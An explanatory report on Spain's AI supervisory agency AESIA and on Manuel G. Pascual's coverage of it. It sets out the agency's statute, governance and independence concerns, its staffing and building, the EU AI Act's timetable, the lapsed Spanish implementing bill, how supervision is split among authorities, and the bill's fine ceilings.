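# Manuel G. Pascual's reporting on Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) and national AI policy

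## Pascual's reporting, the agency and the law it enforces

Manuel G. Pascual is a Spanish journalist who writes about technology and AI regulation for the newspaper El País. Spain's main AI regulator is the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), a state agency in the Galician city of A Coruña. Its main task is to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Spain formally created the agency before the EU adopted the Act, and the government still emphasises this. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a set of slides from the prime minister's office, presents Spain as the first European country with an agency to supervise AI. Founding an agency early doesn't make it ready to investigate companies, and this distinction matters when reading press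 coverage of AESIA.

### Pascual's work

The firmest evidence of Pascual's position at the paper dates from 2020, so it cannot establish what his job is now. In May of that year, the masthead of El País Retina (2020), the newspaper's technology magazine, listed him as *jefe de redacción*, roughly a managing editor, under the director Bernardo Marín García. The June issue of El País Retina (2020) lists him in the same post.

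The website of CILAC, a Latin American and Caribbean science forum connected with UNESCO's Montevideo office, has an author page for Manu González Pascual. This is very probably the same person, since the e-mail address on the Retina masthead also expands the "G." to González. The page gives headlines and one-sentence summaries for four later pieces, published from December 2022 to April 2023. Two are interviews, with the American critic Jonathan Crary, who wants to limit the internet to keep the planet habitable, and with Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official who worked on its international declaration on the ethics of algorithms. A third is about a DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Stratego like an expert. Only the fourth, from 28 March 2023, is about Spanish AI policy. It is a news report that three members of the government's AI Advisory Council, a group of outside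 experts, had left in protest at a scientific agreement between Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

None of Pascual's articles on AESIA or Spanish AI policy was available in full, so attributing a view of the agency to him would be guesswork.

The resignations are indirectly relevant to AESIA. The agreement was almost certainly the one described in La Moncloa's *ADIA Lab chooses Spain as its European headquarters* (2023), which the government announced a week before the headline. ADIA Lab, a research centre for data science and computing, was to open its European base in Granada, with research in five areas, an advanced training programme and industrial applications. Carme Artigas, then secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, took part in the signing ceremony. AlgorithmWatch's *Abu Dhabi petrodollars land in European AI but opacity sparks criticism* reports that Abu Dhabi's sovereign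 wealth fund had created the centre, and that some academics and activists suspected the emirate wanted more from the deal than scientific progress.

Members of an advisory council who object to a deal like this can do little more than resign. A supervisor has legal powers, so its independence from the government matters more. AESIA belongs to the same secretariat of state that Artigas led at the time.

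### What AESIA is

AESIA is part of the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service, through the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. AESIA's *Información Institucional* gives the agency's purpose as ensuring the safe and ethical use of AI in Spain by removing or reducing risks to such things as safety, privacy, health, equal treatment and fundamental rights. The agency shares this work with other public bodies. Besides supervision, its functions include advice, public awareness and training.

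BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), a decree in Spain's official gazette, contains the agency's statute. According to its preamble, parliament had authorised a state agency with its own legal personality and assets, autonomy in management and administrative powers. That autonomy is limited at the top, where María González Veracruz was both president of AESIA and secretary of state for digitalisation and AI in April 2026, according to La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026). The director general, Alberto Gago, handles daily management. AESIA (2025) presented him in December 2025 as the successor to its first director, Ignasi Belda.

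The EU's AI Act does not plainly forbid a member of the government from presiding over the supervisor. It requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", a weaker standard than the "complete independence" that EU law demands of data protection authorities. The arrangement is still awkward, because the same official promotes Spain's AI industry and presides over the body that may have to penalise it. The conflict would be greatest in a case against a government project.

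### The risk tiers

In González Pascual's summary of her interview, Ramos compared AI with medicines, arguing that technology, like a drug, should have to pass quality standards before it goes on sale. The AI Act applies a version of this idea to some systems but not to most. *La regulacion de la IA en Europa* (2025), a Spanish legal study, discusses this risk-based approach and compares the Act with the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, whose drafting ended in March 2024.

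The Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use, and it bans some practices outright. These include social scoring, harmful manipulation, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. In May 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La Unión Europea acuerda la propuesta de España de prohibir los ‘deepfakes’* (2026), EU negotiators accepted a Spanish proposal to extend the bans to AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. The ban would cover putting such systems on the market as well as using them.

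High-risk systems are legal on conditions. There are two ways into this category:

- The AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside inspection under EU law. Many medical devices and lifts are examples.
- The use appears on a list in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, access to essential services, policing and migration.

A provider (the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Providers of systems that profile people cannot make this argument. Unless a system is exempt, its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and build in record-keeping and human oversight. The provider must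 then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements.

For most uses on the list, the provider carries out that assessment itself. Unlike a medicine, the system doesn't need an authority's approval before it goes on sale. A company selling software that ranks job applicants can declare its own product compliant. The first official to look at the file may be an inspector who arrives after a complaint, and if there is no inspector, no official checks the declaration. How well the law works in practice therefore depends heavily on the capacity of agencies like AESIA.

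The level below this carries duties to inform people, which AESIA's guide to the rules divides between providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system. Providers must design their systems so that people know, for instance, that they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to certain uses or content, such as deepfakes. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces hardly any new duties.

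General-purpose models, including those behind the big chatbots, come under separate rules, and the European Commission supervises the companies that provide them. AESIA may therefore have authority over a Spanish firm's recruitment tool but very little over the American or Chinese model inside it.

### What national authorities must do

Each member state must name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that carry out third-party conformity assessments. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale or in use, which is where most enforcement happens. It receives complaints and reports of serious incidents, and it can demand documents and data and, if those are not enough, access to source code.

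If such an authority has reason to think that a hiring system puts applicants' rights at risk, it evaluates the system against the Act. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, and it must inform the Commission and the other member states, which can object. Fines are separate. The Act sets the maximum fines, but each state has to write its own rules on penalties. For prohibited practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

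Spain's version of those rules is in the AI governance bill, which Congress opened to amendments until 30 June 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026). According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), the authorities that already regulate machinery, toys, vehicles and medical devices would keep responsibility for them. AESIA would supervise most systems outside product law, such as those for employment, biometrics or education, with some going to the data protection authority (AEPD) and the governing council of the judiciary. EU law limits how Spain can assign this work, because the Act requires the supervisor of AI in policing, migration and justice to be as independent as a data protection authority. AESIA would struggle to show that independence while a secretary of state presides over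 it.

### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages.

| Date | What begins or ends |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on prohibited practices begin |
| 2 August 2025 | The provisions on penalties begin; deadline for naming national authorities; duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties begin; original date for high-risk uses on the Annex III list |
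| 2 December 2026 | Grace period for marking AI-generated content ends |
| 2 August 2027 | Original date for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The bans therefore applied for six months before the Act's penalty provisions did. Spain's own legislation came later still. The bans had already begun when the cabinet approved a first draft in March 2025, as the ministry's *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025) records.

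The EU set out to move the two high-risk dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law, partly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were behind schedule. It wanted to delay the high-risk duties until the standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The 7 May 2026 agreement that included the deepfake ban came out of the negotiations on this package.

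An agreement between negotiators does not change the law until Parliament and the Council adopt it and the EU's Official Journal publishes it. AESIA's guide is some evidence that this happened, because it includes a grace period to 2 December 2026 that was not in the Act as it stood in 2024. The agency was therefore working from an amended timetable, but that timetable may have been agreed and still awaiting adoption. If the amendment took effect before 2 August 2026, companies with listed high-risk systems have gained more than a year to comply; otherwise, their duties have applied since that day. Either way, the original bans have applied since February 2025.

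### What a newspaper can establish about readiness

To be ready, AESIA needs legal powers, people who can use them, and working procedures for handling a case. Journalists are well placed to find out about some of this. Reporting on the 2023 resignations is a fair example of what they do best, because an official announcement of an agreement rarely explains why the government's own advisers object to it, but a reporter can ask them. A reporter can likewise record what a former AESIA employee says about unfilled posts, or find a company that complained and never got an answer. Such testimony can show that something went wrong in a particular case, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that happens.

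The official gazettes set out AESIA's legal powers. A minister's statement that the agency "will fine" companies doesn't give it the power to do so, even if a newspaper quotes the statement accurately. Checking its staffing requires the list of posts and a count of those filled. The AI Act provides another source, because member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff, with the first report due by 2 August 2025. For procedures, there is AESIA's own planning document, which has headings for a personnel policy, a training plan, internal procedures, quality control and computer systems. The document shows what the agency intended to do, but confirming that it did so requires later accounts, activity reports or, best of all, the case files.

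Official announcements need to be read as carefully as press reports. La Moncloa (2024) announced the agency's "entry into operation" in June 2024, but staff began working on site in A Coruña only in February 2025, in temporary premises, according to the ministry's *La AESIA comienza su actividad presencial en la ciudad de A Coruña* (2025). A newspaper that wrote in the summer of 2024 that Spain's AI supervisor was operating would have reported the government's position correctly without telling readers whether anyone was there to handle complaints.

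## How AESIA was created, staffed and housed

Spain's 2022 budget law, passed in December 2021, authorised the government to promote a law creating AESIA. A law on start-ups provided for the agency a year later, and in August 2023 the cabinet approved its statute in BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023). The drafters worked from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and wrote that Spain was preparing for future duties. Until those duties applied, they expected AESIA to supervise on a voluntary basis, partly through quality seals for responsible AI.

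This shaped the first organisation chart. The department that would investigate companies and prepare penalties was in the same subdirectorate as the departments for trend-watching, outside partnerships and public awareness. It also had to design a certification scheme and propose annual prizes for organisations that earned its seal.

AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), the official memorandum on the agency's design, costs and first tasks, gives its budget. The 2023 budget set aside €5 million for supervising AI, but the planners expected to spend only about €1.45 million that year because hiring would be gradual. For 2024 they planned €2,508,181 for staff and €2,491,819 for everything else. These add up to exactly €5 million, which suggests that the planners fitted the agency to the money available rather than working out what supervision would cost.

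### The contest for the seat

The government chose the city before it had created the agency. A March 2022 decree had set the procedure for deciding where new state bodies should go. According to the trade site esmartcity.es (2022), candidates to host AESIA needed a strong base of AI companies and research, and the ability to train and attract people with technical, legal and social-science skills. The choice also had to serve territorial cohesion. The official gazette published the order opening the contest on 5 October 2022, and A Coruña's council held an urgent session about it that month, according to the minutes (Ayuntamiento de A Coruña, 2022).

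Sixteen places applied to host AESIA. On 5 December the cabinet chose A Coruña, which the commission assessing the bids had unanimously recommended. According to esmartcity.es (2022), the government's reasons included decentralising the public sector, attracting skilled people to Galicia, fighting depopulation and creating jobs. The local university's support seems to have helped the bid. In Universidade da Coruña's *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026), AESIA's director, Alberto Gago, calls that support fundamental to the agency's presence in the city.

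Most of those reasons concern regional policy. AESIA's memorandum warned that the location would require a large share of the first employees to leave their existing posts and move house. It listed an incentive plan among the agency's first tasks and budgeted about €281,000 for relocation in 2024. If people refused to move, the agency would have to fill the vacancies as quickly as possible.

### Who governs the agency and who appoints them

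The 2023 statute reserves AESIA's presidency for the secretary of state, who chairs a governing council with eight other members:

- the agency's director;
- four officials from the digital ministry;
- one official from the finance ministry and one from the industry ministry;
- one AI expert, whom the government's AI Advisory Council and a second consultative body propose jointly.

The digital minister appoints these members. The president and the ministry's four officials hold five of the nine votes, so they can pass any decision without the support of the director, the other ministries or the expert. Only one seat has an outside nomination, which depends partly on the AI Advisory Council. González Pascual reported three resignations from that council in 2023.

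The council appoints and dismisses the director, but only on the president's proposal, and the statute sets no fixed term. The director proposes the heads of the agency's units, who must be career civil servants from the highest category.

The August 2024 memorandum would add officials from five more ministries to the council, including health, justice and the interior, and give the director a five-year term. It would also let the secretariat of state name the expert, removing the only outside nomination. These changes would have made the director more secure and let the government choose all the other members. They had not become law by October 2024, when the consolidated statute at BOE still showed no amendments. In February 2025, esmartcity.es (2025) described a council of six ministry representatives, one expert and the director, which matches the 2023 version.

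### Two directors

The statute took effect on 3 September 2023 and allowed three months to set up the governing council, which was to name a director at its first session. The ministry announced the council's members that December, with Carme Artigas as president, according to esmartcity.es (2023), but the search for a director began only on 8 April 2024. The government therefore missed its own deadline, because the council either held its first session without naming a director or held that session six months late.

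The search for a director-general was fairly open. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024) reports that there were 106 candidates and that a committee of experts advised the president. The council appointed Belda on 12 June 2024. The official notice, BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024), confirms that the president proposed him, as the statute requires.

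Belda stayed for about eighteen months, until Gago replaced him in December 2025. The five-year term in the memorandum would have run until June 2029. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function praised Belda as the architect of the agency's launch in its announcement, *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025), which gives no sign of a quarrel. The ministry had presented Belda through his professional and academic career in AI, whereas it credited Gago with government programmes such as the national quantum strategy and the AI sandbox. Gago was still director in October 2026.

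### Staff

Under AESIA's memorandum, the agency would have 23 people in its first year and 41 from 2024, unless its powers grew. When Gago took over, the ministry said the staff would reach 55, about a third more than the earlier plan. That figure was a forecast, so it does not show how many people worked there when the AI Act's transparency duties began in August 2026.

The budget for the 41 posts gives the best picture of the organisation that the planners had in mind.

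| Part of the agency | Posts | Of which secretarial |
|---|---|---|
| Director and support unit | 9 | 2 |
| Reports and testing environments | 7 | 1 |
| Certification, supervision, trends, coordination and training | 8 | 1 |
| General secretariat and its four divisions (personnel, finance, legal, general affairs) | 17 | 5 |
| Total | 41 | 9 |

Internal services were to have more posts than the two specialist subdirectorates, although the four people in the legal division would also assess penalty cases. A small agency can't avoid some of this, since it needs a payroll and a procurement office just as a large one does. Still, only eight people would have covered supervision, certification, training and the rest of their subdirectorate's work.

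The memorandum also contains a newer structure that gives supervision its own subdirectorate. That suits an enforcement body better, but the subdirectorate's initial staff was three: a deputy director, a technical specialist and a secretary. The posts listed for this first phase add up to 22, not 23, and the cost tables still follow the old structure. The document was revised in August 2024 but still includes a spending forecast for "the rest of" 2023. Its staffing figures are best treated as rough intentions.

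The job titles also make it hard to tell what skills the agency was looking for, because most are civil-service grades, such as head of section, that could describe an engineer, an economist or a lawyer. A senior specialist would cost €73,000 to €77,000 a year including social security, and a technician on an employment contract €29,415. The technician's figure looks low for anyone who could analyse how a company's recruitment model works.

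The law also limits hiring from industry. Under the statute, only civil servants may do work that involves exercising public powers. A machine-learning engineer on an ordinary contract could therefore test a system and advise on the results, but a civil servant would have to conduct the official investigation. The 2024 plan set aside about €1.17 million, enough to pay for sixteen senior specialists, for "studies and technical work", which probably means buying outside expertise.

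Meanwhile, the memorandum expanded AESIA's work beyond supervision to include an AI safety institute, a think tank and a national centre that would certify high-risk systems. The centre's head would choose its members from AESIA's existing staff. The promise that the centre would be independent is difficult to keep in an agency this small, where its members' colleagues might have to inspect a product it had certified.

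### The building

One criterion in the 2022 contest was whether a city could provide a suitable, equipped building. A Coruña offered La Terraza, in the Méndez Núñez gardens, and the 2023 statute made it the agency's official seat. The city was to hand it over when the cabinet approved the statute that August.

Almost eighteen months later, La Terraza was still not in use. In *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña*, dated 14 February 2025, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function said the staff would work in another building, the Casa de Veeduría, during the works at La Terraza. They had previously teleworked, according to esmartcity.es. The announcement of Gago's appointment credits Belda with installing the agency at its headquarters in A Coruña, but that could refer to either building. The date of a move to La Terraza remains unconfirmed.

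The delay in opening the building mattered less than the delay in appointing a director, because much of a supervisor's work is reading files, which staff can do from home. The unfinished office probably made recruitment harder, since the agency was asking people to move to Galicia to work there. In March 2025 the magazine La Marea (2025) wrote that AESIA was not yet fully operating. That was a fair description, since its staff had met in a shared office for the first time a month earlier.

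### The dispute over independence

In February 2023, before AESIA opened, AlgorithmWatch's *What to expect from Europe’s first AI oversight agency* criticized the plan as very friendly to industry, with little room for civil society. The statute approved six months later supports the point about industry. It lists twelve areas of competence, and only one covers supervision and penalties. The others include stimulating the AI market and creating a voluntary certification scheme that avoids overregulation.

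The government has always been open about this double purpose. Its slides presenting the agency, La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024), describe AESIA as central to gaining the benefits of AI while minimising the risks. Gago similarly says in Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026) that AI is not out of control and needs more transparency to earn trust. A month later, in Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026), he says he wants regulation to give companies a competitive advantage and not to be a barrier to innovation. A regulator can usefully help firms comply and still punish those that break the law, but AESIA has only a few dozen employees, so promotion leaves them less time for inspections.

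The government has created an ideas laboratory with an advisory committee of about thirty outside experts. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, they are to propose initiatives on how AI affects women, children, disinformation and work. Academics and others can give their views there, but under the statute they have no vote on how the agency runs.

AESIA's dependence on the ministry is the more serious problem. The director, who decides penalty cases, reports to the president and must manage the agency according to the ministry's guidelines. The digital and finance ministries approve the four-year management contract that sets the agency's objectives and maximum staff, and the draft budget passes through both. Even the internal commission that checks AESIA's impartiality consists of council members the president has proposed.

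When the government opened the contest for the seat in 2022, it promised the agency "autonomy" and "independence", according to esmartcity.es. The statute provides for a narrower "technical independence", based on the training, professionalism and individual responsibility of the staff. This should protect an official's judgement that, for example, a hiring system discriminates against women. It gives much less protection to the decision to open a case, where political pressure is more likely.

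AESIA's memorandum explains the choice of a state agency by comparing four legal forms. A public business entity would have had to fund itself mainly from market income. A state-owned company could exercise public powers only if a law granted them. Keeping the work inside the ministry, under special rules for EU recovery money, would have meant losing uncommitted funds at the end of each year. A state agency has public powers and its own list of posts, and it can carry a surplus forward.

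The choice is easy to defend when compared with those three alternatives. A supervisor that relied on selling services to the companies it inspects would be worse than one that relies on a ministry. But the comparison omits, without explanation, an independent authority like the AEPD, which is the obvious alternative for anyone worried about government influence. It focuses on flexible management and spending recovery funds on time. Parts of it seem to come from a file about another body, because they refer to the state's digital administration department and list benefits such as reusing assets and a "common technological model". The comparison explains why the government wanted an agency that was easy to manage but doesn't answer the criticism about independence.

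The statute does contain some protections. Career civil servants are hard to remove for an unwelcome finding, companies can challenge the agency's decisions in court, and parliament receives an annual activity report. There is also no evidence that a minister has interfered in a case.

AESIA can also examine AI systems in public administrations on its own initiative and issue binding reports on whether they may continue. If it reviewed a system belonging to the digital ministry, that ministry's secretary of state could propose dismissing the director responsible for the review. AESIA can only examine systems it knows about, and La Marea reported in March 2025 that nobody knew how many algorithms were in use in Spain.

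## Whether AESIA can investigate and fine

As of December 2026, AESIA can investigate how a company uses AI, but it almost certainly cannot fine that company under the AI Act. Spain first needs a law that defines the offences and gives someone the power to punish them. The AI governance bill would have done both, but it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in the autumn.

### The power to fine

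There is no confirmed article by Pascual on this question, but other journalists have answered it. Pachi Lanzas wrote in *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (El Plural, September 2026) that AESIA had had full power since August 2025 to impose penalties of up to €35 million.

The date and the sum both come from the AI Act's provisions on penalties, which leave the rules to the member states and don't give any particular agency the power to penalise. In an August 2026 dossier on the bill, the documentation department of the Congreso de los Diputados says each state still has to name the authorities, set the procedure for penalties, regulate inspections and make sure that someone can penalise companies.

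The government wrote in the bill's preamble, which the Congreso de los Diputados published in June 2026, that only a rule with the rank of a law can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. AESIA's statute in the BOE is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. It can make the director responsible for deciding penalty cases, but it can't define the infringements.

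AESIA doesn't gain the power to fine just because an EU regulation applies directly in Spain, which is the best argument for El Plural's version. The AI Act's bans do apply directly, and companies have had to obey them since February 2025, but the Act leaves member states to decide who can punish a breach. They can even give the task to their courts. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, differs in that it gives each data protection authority the power to fine. If AESIA had held that power since August 2025, the government would have had little reason to call the bill's penalty rules indispensable ten months later.

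AESIA needs less legal authority to supervise companies than to fine them. Its statute already lists supervision among its functions, and an official doesn't need a scale of fines to ask a company for documents or to test a product. However, the Act gives its strongest investigative powers, such as access to source code, to the market surveillance authorities that each state designates, and the bill was supposed to make that designation for Spain. A company that received a demand for source code today could argue that no Spanish law has designated AESIA. The government could reply that the Act doesn't require the designation to be made by law.

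According to the dossier, Ireland designated its authorities through regulations in July 2025, but the bill that would set penalties reached its parliament only in June 2026.

AESIA may therefore have opened inquiries without being able to fine anyone. Spain's constitution forbids retroactive penalties, so a future law would probably not allow fines for breaches that ended before it took effect.

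### How the bill ran out of time

The cabinet approved the first draft in March 2025 and chose an urgent procedure, with public comments open until 26 March (ESMARTCITY, 2025). It approved the final version fourteen months later, on 26 May 2026, and sent it to Congress, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública.

The bill went to the economic affairs committee on 8 June, and Congress published it four days later. In August the documentation department was still preparing material for the debate. The term then ended, and on 5 October *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), an article by Civio, which monitors Spain's public institutions, reported that more than 300 pending initiatives had lapsed. The AI bill was almost certainly among them, because it would otherwise have had to pass the committee, the full Congress and the Senate in about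 a month.

The next parliament will need a new bill. A government could reuse the old text, but it would have to go through every parliamentary stage again. A decree-law would be quicker, since it becomes law immediately and Congress votes on it within 30 days. Most of the bill could in principle be passed this way, because only three of its provisions needed an organic law, which requires an absolute majority in Congress. Two of those provisions cover remote biometric identification, mainly by the police, and the third covers elections.

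Spain isn't unusually late. Germany passed its implementing law, including authorities and penalties, on 28 July 2026. According to the dossier, that summer Italy's government was still consulting parliament on a decree about its authorities' powers, and France was still debating its legislation. Spain's delay is more noticeable only because it created its agency so early.

### Who would have supervised what

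The lapsed text is still the best guide to what a new bill might contain. It divided supervision among authorities by subject, on the theory that each knows its own field.

| Authority | Main areas in the 2026 bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and emotion inference at work or school; AI in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and most essential services; transparency duties |
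| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Face databases built by scraping; biometric sorting by sensitive traits; most other biometric identification; migration, asylum and borders |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Crime prediction by profiling; real-time biometric identification by police; other AI in policing and the courts |
| Bank of Spain and CNMV (the securities regulator) | Credit scoring by the firms that each supervises |
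| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |

AESIA was also the reserve authority, so it would have handled anything the bill didn't mention, until the cabinet chose someone else. If a product regulator reported that it lacked the staff, money or technology to supervise AI, AESIA would have taken over the work, although the bill gave AESIA no extra staff to do so.

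The oddest assignment is policing, which goes to the judiciary's council. The council governs judges and has no obvious expertise in police software, but it is independent of the government, as the AI Act requires in this area.

Elections raised the same problem. In the March 2025 draft, according to ESMARTCITY, the Central Electoral Board would have watched for prohibited practices in democratic processes. The 2026 bill instead gave AESIA the high-risk systems that people use to influence votes, but only after a reform of the agency. Within six months of the law taking effect, the government would have had to propose rules guaranteeing AESIA's full independence, including:

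- freedom from instructions by any public or private body;
- a transparent way of appointing its leaders;
- fixed terms and a closed list of grounds for dismissal;
- sufficient technical, financial and human resources.

This would have answered most of the criticism of AESIA's dependence on the digital ministry. But the bill only required the government to start the process within six months and set no deadline for finishing it. Meanwhile, AESIA could have supervised and issued fines in its other areas with a secretary of state still presiding over it.

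Splitting the work this way creates overlaps. Suppose a shop installs one camera system that recognises known customers and also estimates their mood. The AEPD would supervise the recognition and AESIA the mood estimates. Jove Villares (2025), a legal study of the first draft, identifies the areas where such overlaps are most likely and coordination is therefore most necessary. The 2026 bill required an authority to consult any other authority whose interests its decision might affect, with ten working days for a reply. It also created a joint committee chaired by AESIA, which could have discussed the shop's cameras. AESIA couldn't have imposed a solution, because the committee's decisions would not bind the judiciary's council or independent authorities such as the AEPD.

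### Public bodies

The bill exempted public bodies from fines. If a ministry broke the rules, the supervisor would have declared the infringement, issued a warning and ordered corrections. Individual officials could still have faced disciplinary proceedings. The AI Act allows the exemption because it lets each state decide how far fines apply to its own administration.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a fine on a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another. But the exemption leaves the supervisor dependent on publicity and on the ministry's willingness to comply.

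The bill tried to make the state's own AI systems easier to find. Each state body would have appointed an AI delegate, and an inventory would have covered the AI systems involved in electronic administrative procedures. The inventory only had to list each system's category and the companies or bodies responsible for it, so a citizen could have learned that a ministry used a high-risk system without learning how it worked. The scheme excluded regional and local administrations, as well as defence, national security, cybersecurity and many anti-fraud systems. A separate amendment would have strengthened the secrecy of the tax authority's AI.

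### What the data protection authority objected to

The AEPD reviewed an earlier version of the bill, which had 37 articles instead of the final 41. It objected most sharply to the government's claim that the law would cost nothing because supervisors could sign agreements with AESIA for the most technical work and AESIA already had staff. AEPD (2026) replied that this breached the AI Act, which obliges states to give their authorities adequate resources. Handling complaints, recording incidents, inspecting companies and warning the public also require staff.

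The AEPD had already estimated that it needed a new AI subdirectorate with 31 posts and 7 support posts, for about €3 million. It then asked for 7 more posts, for €450,000, to cover duties that the later draft had added. The total of 45 posts is more than the 41 in AESIA's original staffing plan for the whole agency. An authority has an interest in asking for a generous budget, but even half that number would be hard to reconcile with a cost of zero. The bill that reached Congress contained no money for the AEPD.

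On several legal points the final text did move towards the AEPD's position:

- The draft let a department of the digital ministry supervise and penalise the organisations that certify AI systems. The AEPD would itself sometimes play that role, for instance for immigration authorities, and it objected that a ministry could then punish an independent authority. The bill exempted it.
- The AEPD doubted that it should supervise systems for investigating and prosecuting crime. The bill gave these to the judiciary's council.
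- The AEPD found AESIA's authority over "transparency" too vague. The bill tied it to the specific article of the AI Act.

Under the AI Act, police may use real-time biometric identification in public places only if national law expressly provides for it and sets out how to authorise it. The AEPD pointed out that the draft punished police for ignoring the limits of an authorisation that it never created, and the bill in Congress still had this defect. The first draft had included an annex of cases in which authorities could authorise certain AI systems, so the government had probably removed the permission without removing the penalties.

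In June 2026 the headline of ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) presented the bill as a worry for the data protection authority (AEPD). That was fair about resources, but it would be out of date as a description of the whole dispute, because the government had by then accepted several of the AEPD's corrections.

### How large the fines could be

The bill set four ceilings. For a large company, the higher of the two amounts applies.

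| Type of breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | 7% |
| Failure to report a serious incident | €15 million | 3% |
| Serious breach, including most high-risk duties | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Minor breach | €500,000 | 0.5% |

A company with a turnover of €1 billion that commits a prohibited practice can be fined up to €70 million, because 7% of its turnover is more than the fixed sum of €35 million. The percentage gives the higher amount when turnover is above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €40 million can be fined up to €2.8 million.

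These are maximum fines, and a supervisor would also have had to weigh the harm, the number of people affected, and the company's intent and cooperation. A company would have received a 25% discount on the proposed fine for admitting responsibility and another 25% for paying voluntarily. The two discounts together would have reduced a €70 million fine to €35 million, provided that the company gave up its right to appeal.

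Spain's bill also set lower maximum fines than the AI Act allows for most breaches of the duties on high-risk systems. The Act's maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, but the bill classified nearly all of these breaches as "serious", with a ceiling of €7.5 million or 1%. The government described its limits as in line with the Act's thresholds, which is true for prohibited practices but not for these breaches, such as an employer ignoring its duties.

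The people in charge don't sound eager to fine companies either. Gago wants AI rules to give businesses a competitive advantage. Cotino (2026), the AEPD's president, said at an event in November 2025 that his agency was there to make it easier to use AI with safeguards, not to refuse permanently. Neither remark rules out a heavy penalty in a bad case, but both suggest guidance would come first.

### An employer that screens applicants

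Imagine that a Spanish retailer with a turnover of €1 billion buys software that ranks job applicants. The bill put such high-risk systems under AESIA. While the software's maker would answer for its design, the retailer, as the deployer, would have to:

- follow the maker's instructions;
- give human oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the ranking;
- make sure that the data it enters are relevant and representative;
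- monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using it if necessary;
- keep the system's automatic logs;
- tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

An ordinary private employer would not usually have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, because that duty falls mainly on public bodies and companies providing public services. Under other laws, workers' representatives in Spain have had the right since 2021 to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect hiring and working conditions, and the labour inspectorate still has its own powers.

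Suppose an applicant suspects the software marks down women who have taken career breaks. Under the bill, she could have complained through a single window at AESIA. The agency could then have asked for information, inspected the retailer, ordered corrections, closed the complaint with reasons or opened a penalty case. Complaining alone would not have made her a party to that case, and AESIA would have had eighteen months to decide it.

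If AESIA found that nobody at the retailer could overrule the ranking, that would be a serious breach. The maximum fine would be 1 per cent of turnover, or €10 million, because that is more than €7.5 million. If the retailer also used software to infer its employees' emotions when deciding on promotions, that would be a prohibited practice, with a maximum fine of €70 million. A ministry would get a warning instead of a fine for the same breaches.

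AESIA cannot impose any of these fines now. The retailer's high-risk duties have probably not begun either. The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026, according to the Congreso de los Diputados. This very probably moved the start date for hiring systems to 2 December 2027, which gives the next parliament about a year to pass a law before employers have to comply. The ban on inferring employees' emotions already applies, but AESIA cannot enforce it with fines.

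For now, the retailer faces a greater risk from the AEPD. Ranking applicants involves processing their personal data, and the GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for this retailer is €40 million. The AEPD can impose such a fine without a new AI law, but only for a breach of data protection rules. If the software handled personal data lawfully but the retailer failed to keep its logs or train its staff as the AI Act requires, the case would have to wait for a Spanish law.

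## The regulatory sandbox and the national AI strategy

The job site InfoJobs entered its software for ranking job applicants in the Spanish government's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies tried out the AI Act's requirements on their own systems with the authorities' help. The sandbox ran from April 2025 to June 2026. It is the closest Spain has come to applying the rules for high-risk systems, although the government has published little about what happened in it.

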